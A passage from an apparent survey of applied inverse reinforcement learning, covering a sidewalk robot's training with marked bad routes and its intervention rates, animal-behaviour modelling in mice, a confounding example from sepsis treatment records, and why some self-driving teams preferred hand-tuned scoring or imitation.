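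The demonstrations didn't show clearly enough what to avoid, so the researchers also generated variations on the demonstrated routes and asked an operator to mark the unacceptable ones. With $\pi_E$ for the demonstrator and $\pi_B$ for the bad routes, the training problem is

$$\min_\pi\max_r\;J_r(\pi_E)-\big[\alpha J_r(\pi_B)+(1-\alpha)J_r(\pi)\big].$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the usual game between a reward and a policy. Larger values put more weight on giving the bad routes low scores. The table shows results averaged over five test sites, three of which were not in the training data.

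| System | Interventions per 100 m |
|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance only | 10.8 |
| Behavioural cloning (ViNT) | 11.0 |
| CRESTE without bad routes or structured map | 10.9 |
| CRESTE without bad routes | 7.4 |
| CRESTE without structured map | 4.2 |
| Full CRESTE | 1.8 |

IRL alone did no better here than simply avoiding obstacles, and it needed good features and examples of what not to do to improve on that. The robot also completed a 2 km route in an unfamiliar area with one intervention. Each system made only two runs of about 100 m at each of the five sites, and the operators decided when to intervene, so the exact averages are uncertain.

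A robot moving among pedestrians also has to respect unwritten rules about space and movement. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) predicts a reward map from images and people's trajectories, whereas earlier work relied on hand-made features. The method accounts for both the shape of the surroundings and how people move.

### Mice in a maze

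Inverse reinforcement learning is usually applied to animals to explain their behaviour rather than reproduce it. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, analysed recordings of two groups of mice exploring a labyrinth, one of which was thirsty. They modelled the reward as a mixture of several maps of the maze, with weights that change over time, so the model can represent a mouse that looks for water at one moment and explores at another. The method produced interpretable maps for both groups.

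A fixed reward could also explain why the mouse behaves differently after drinking, if thirst is part of its state. A record of positions alone can't distinguish this from a changing reward. Moving the water would be a useful test, because it would show whether the inferred reward predicts new paths.

### Doctors' decisions

Medical records are harder to learn from because doctors often act on information the records leave out. Yu, Ren and Liu (2019) applied deep IRL to sepsis treatment, and Chan and van der Schaar applied AVRIL to similar intensive-care records.

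Suppose half of a doctor's patients are severely ill. The doctor can tell which ones, but the records don't show it. The doctor treats 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Treatment cuts the death rate from 50% to 30% in severe cases and from 5% to 4% in mild ones.

| Patients in the records | Share severely ill | Death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 90% | 27.4% |
| Untreated | 10% | 9.5% |

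Treatment helps both kinds of patient, but in the records it appears to almost triple the death rate. The doctor treats half of all patients, which under softmax choice implies that the doctor values the two options equally. The analyst would have to conclude that the doctor doesn't care about deaths, or likes giving treatment enough to accept about 18 extra deaths per 100 patients. More records would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

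Rust's bus model also includes information that the analyst can't see, but it assumes that this information doesn't affect what happens next. In medicine, hidden information such as the severity of an illness often does. To learn much from the inferred reward, the analyst needs a measure of severity or some source of variation in treatment that is unrelated to it.

### What the working systems had in common

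Google Maps and the Las Vegas car had known or easily predicted transitions. The helicopter team had to learn the dynamics but could check their model in flight.

Features mattered in every application. Large numbers of demonstrations helped Google fit a parameter for every road segment, but the pavement robot could learn from three hours of demonstrations because pretrained vision models already provided many of the features it needed.

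In both systems, IRL improved one part of a design that engineers already understood, and a lot of hand-written knowledge remained. Barnes and colleagues started all their learned rewards from the hand-tuned penalties and didn't allow any road to have a positive total reward. The Las Vegas car still relied on its path generator and safety filter.

### Where developers chose something else

Phan-Minh and colleagues describe hand-tuned scoring as the usual approach in self-driving cars. It is easy to inspect but slow to adjust, and fixing one behaviour often makes another worse. Other teams have used imitation. ChauffeurNet (2019) learned to copy human driving and was trained on many artificially altered examples to teach it to recover from mistakes. Vitelli and colleagues (2021) tested a learned planner with an interpretable fallback layer on a car in San Francisco.

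These choices make sense when the car will keep doing the same kind of driving and the developer has plenty of examples of it. Google instead had to plan for a new destination with almost every request.
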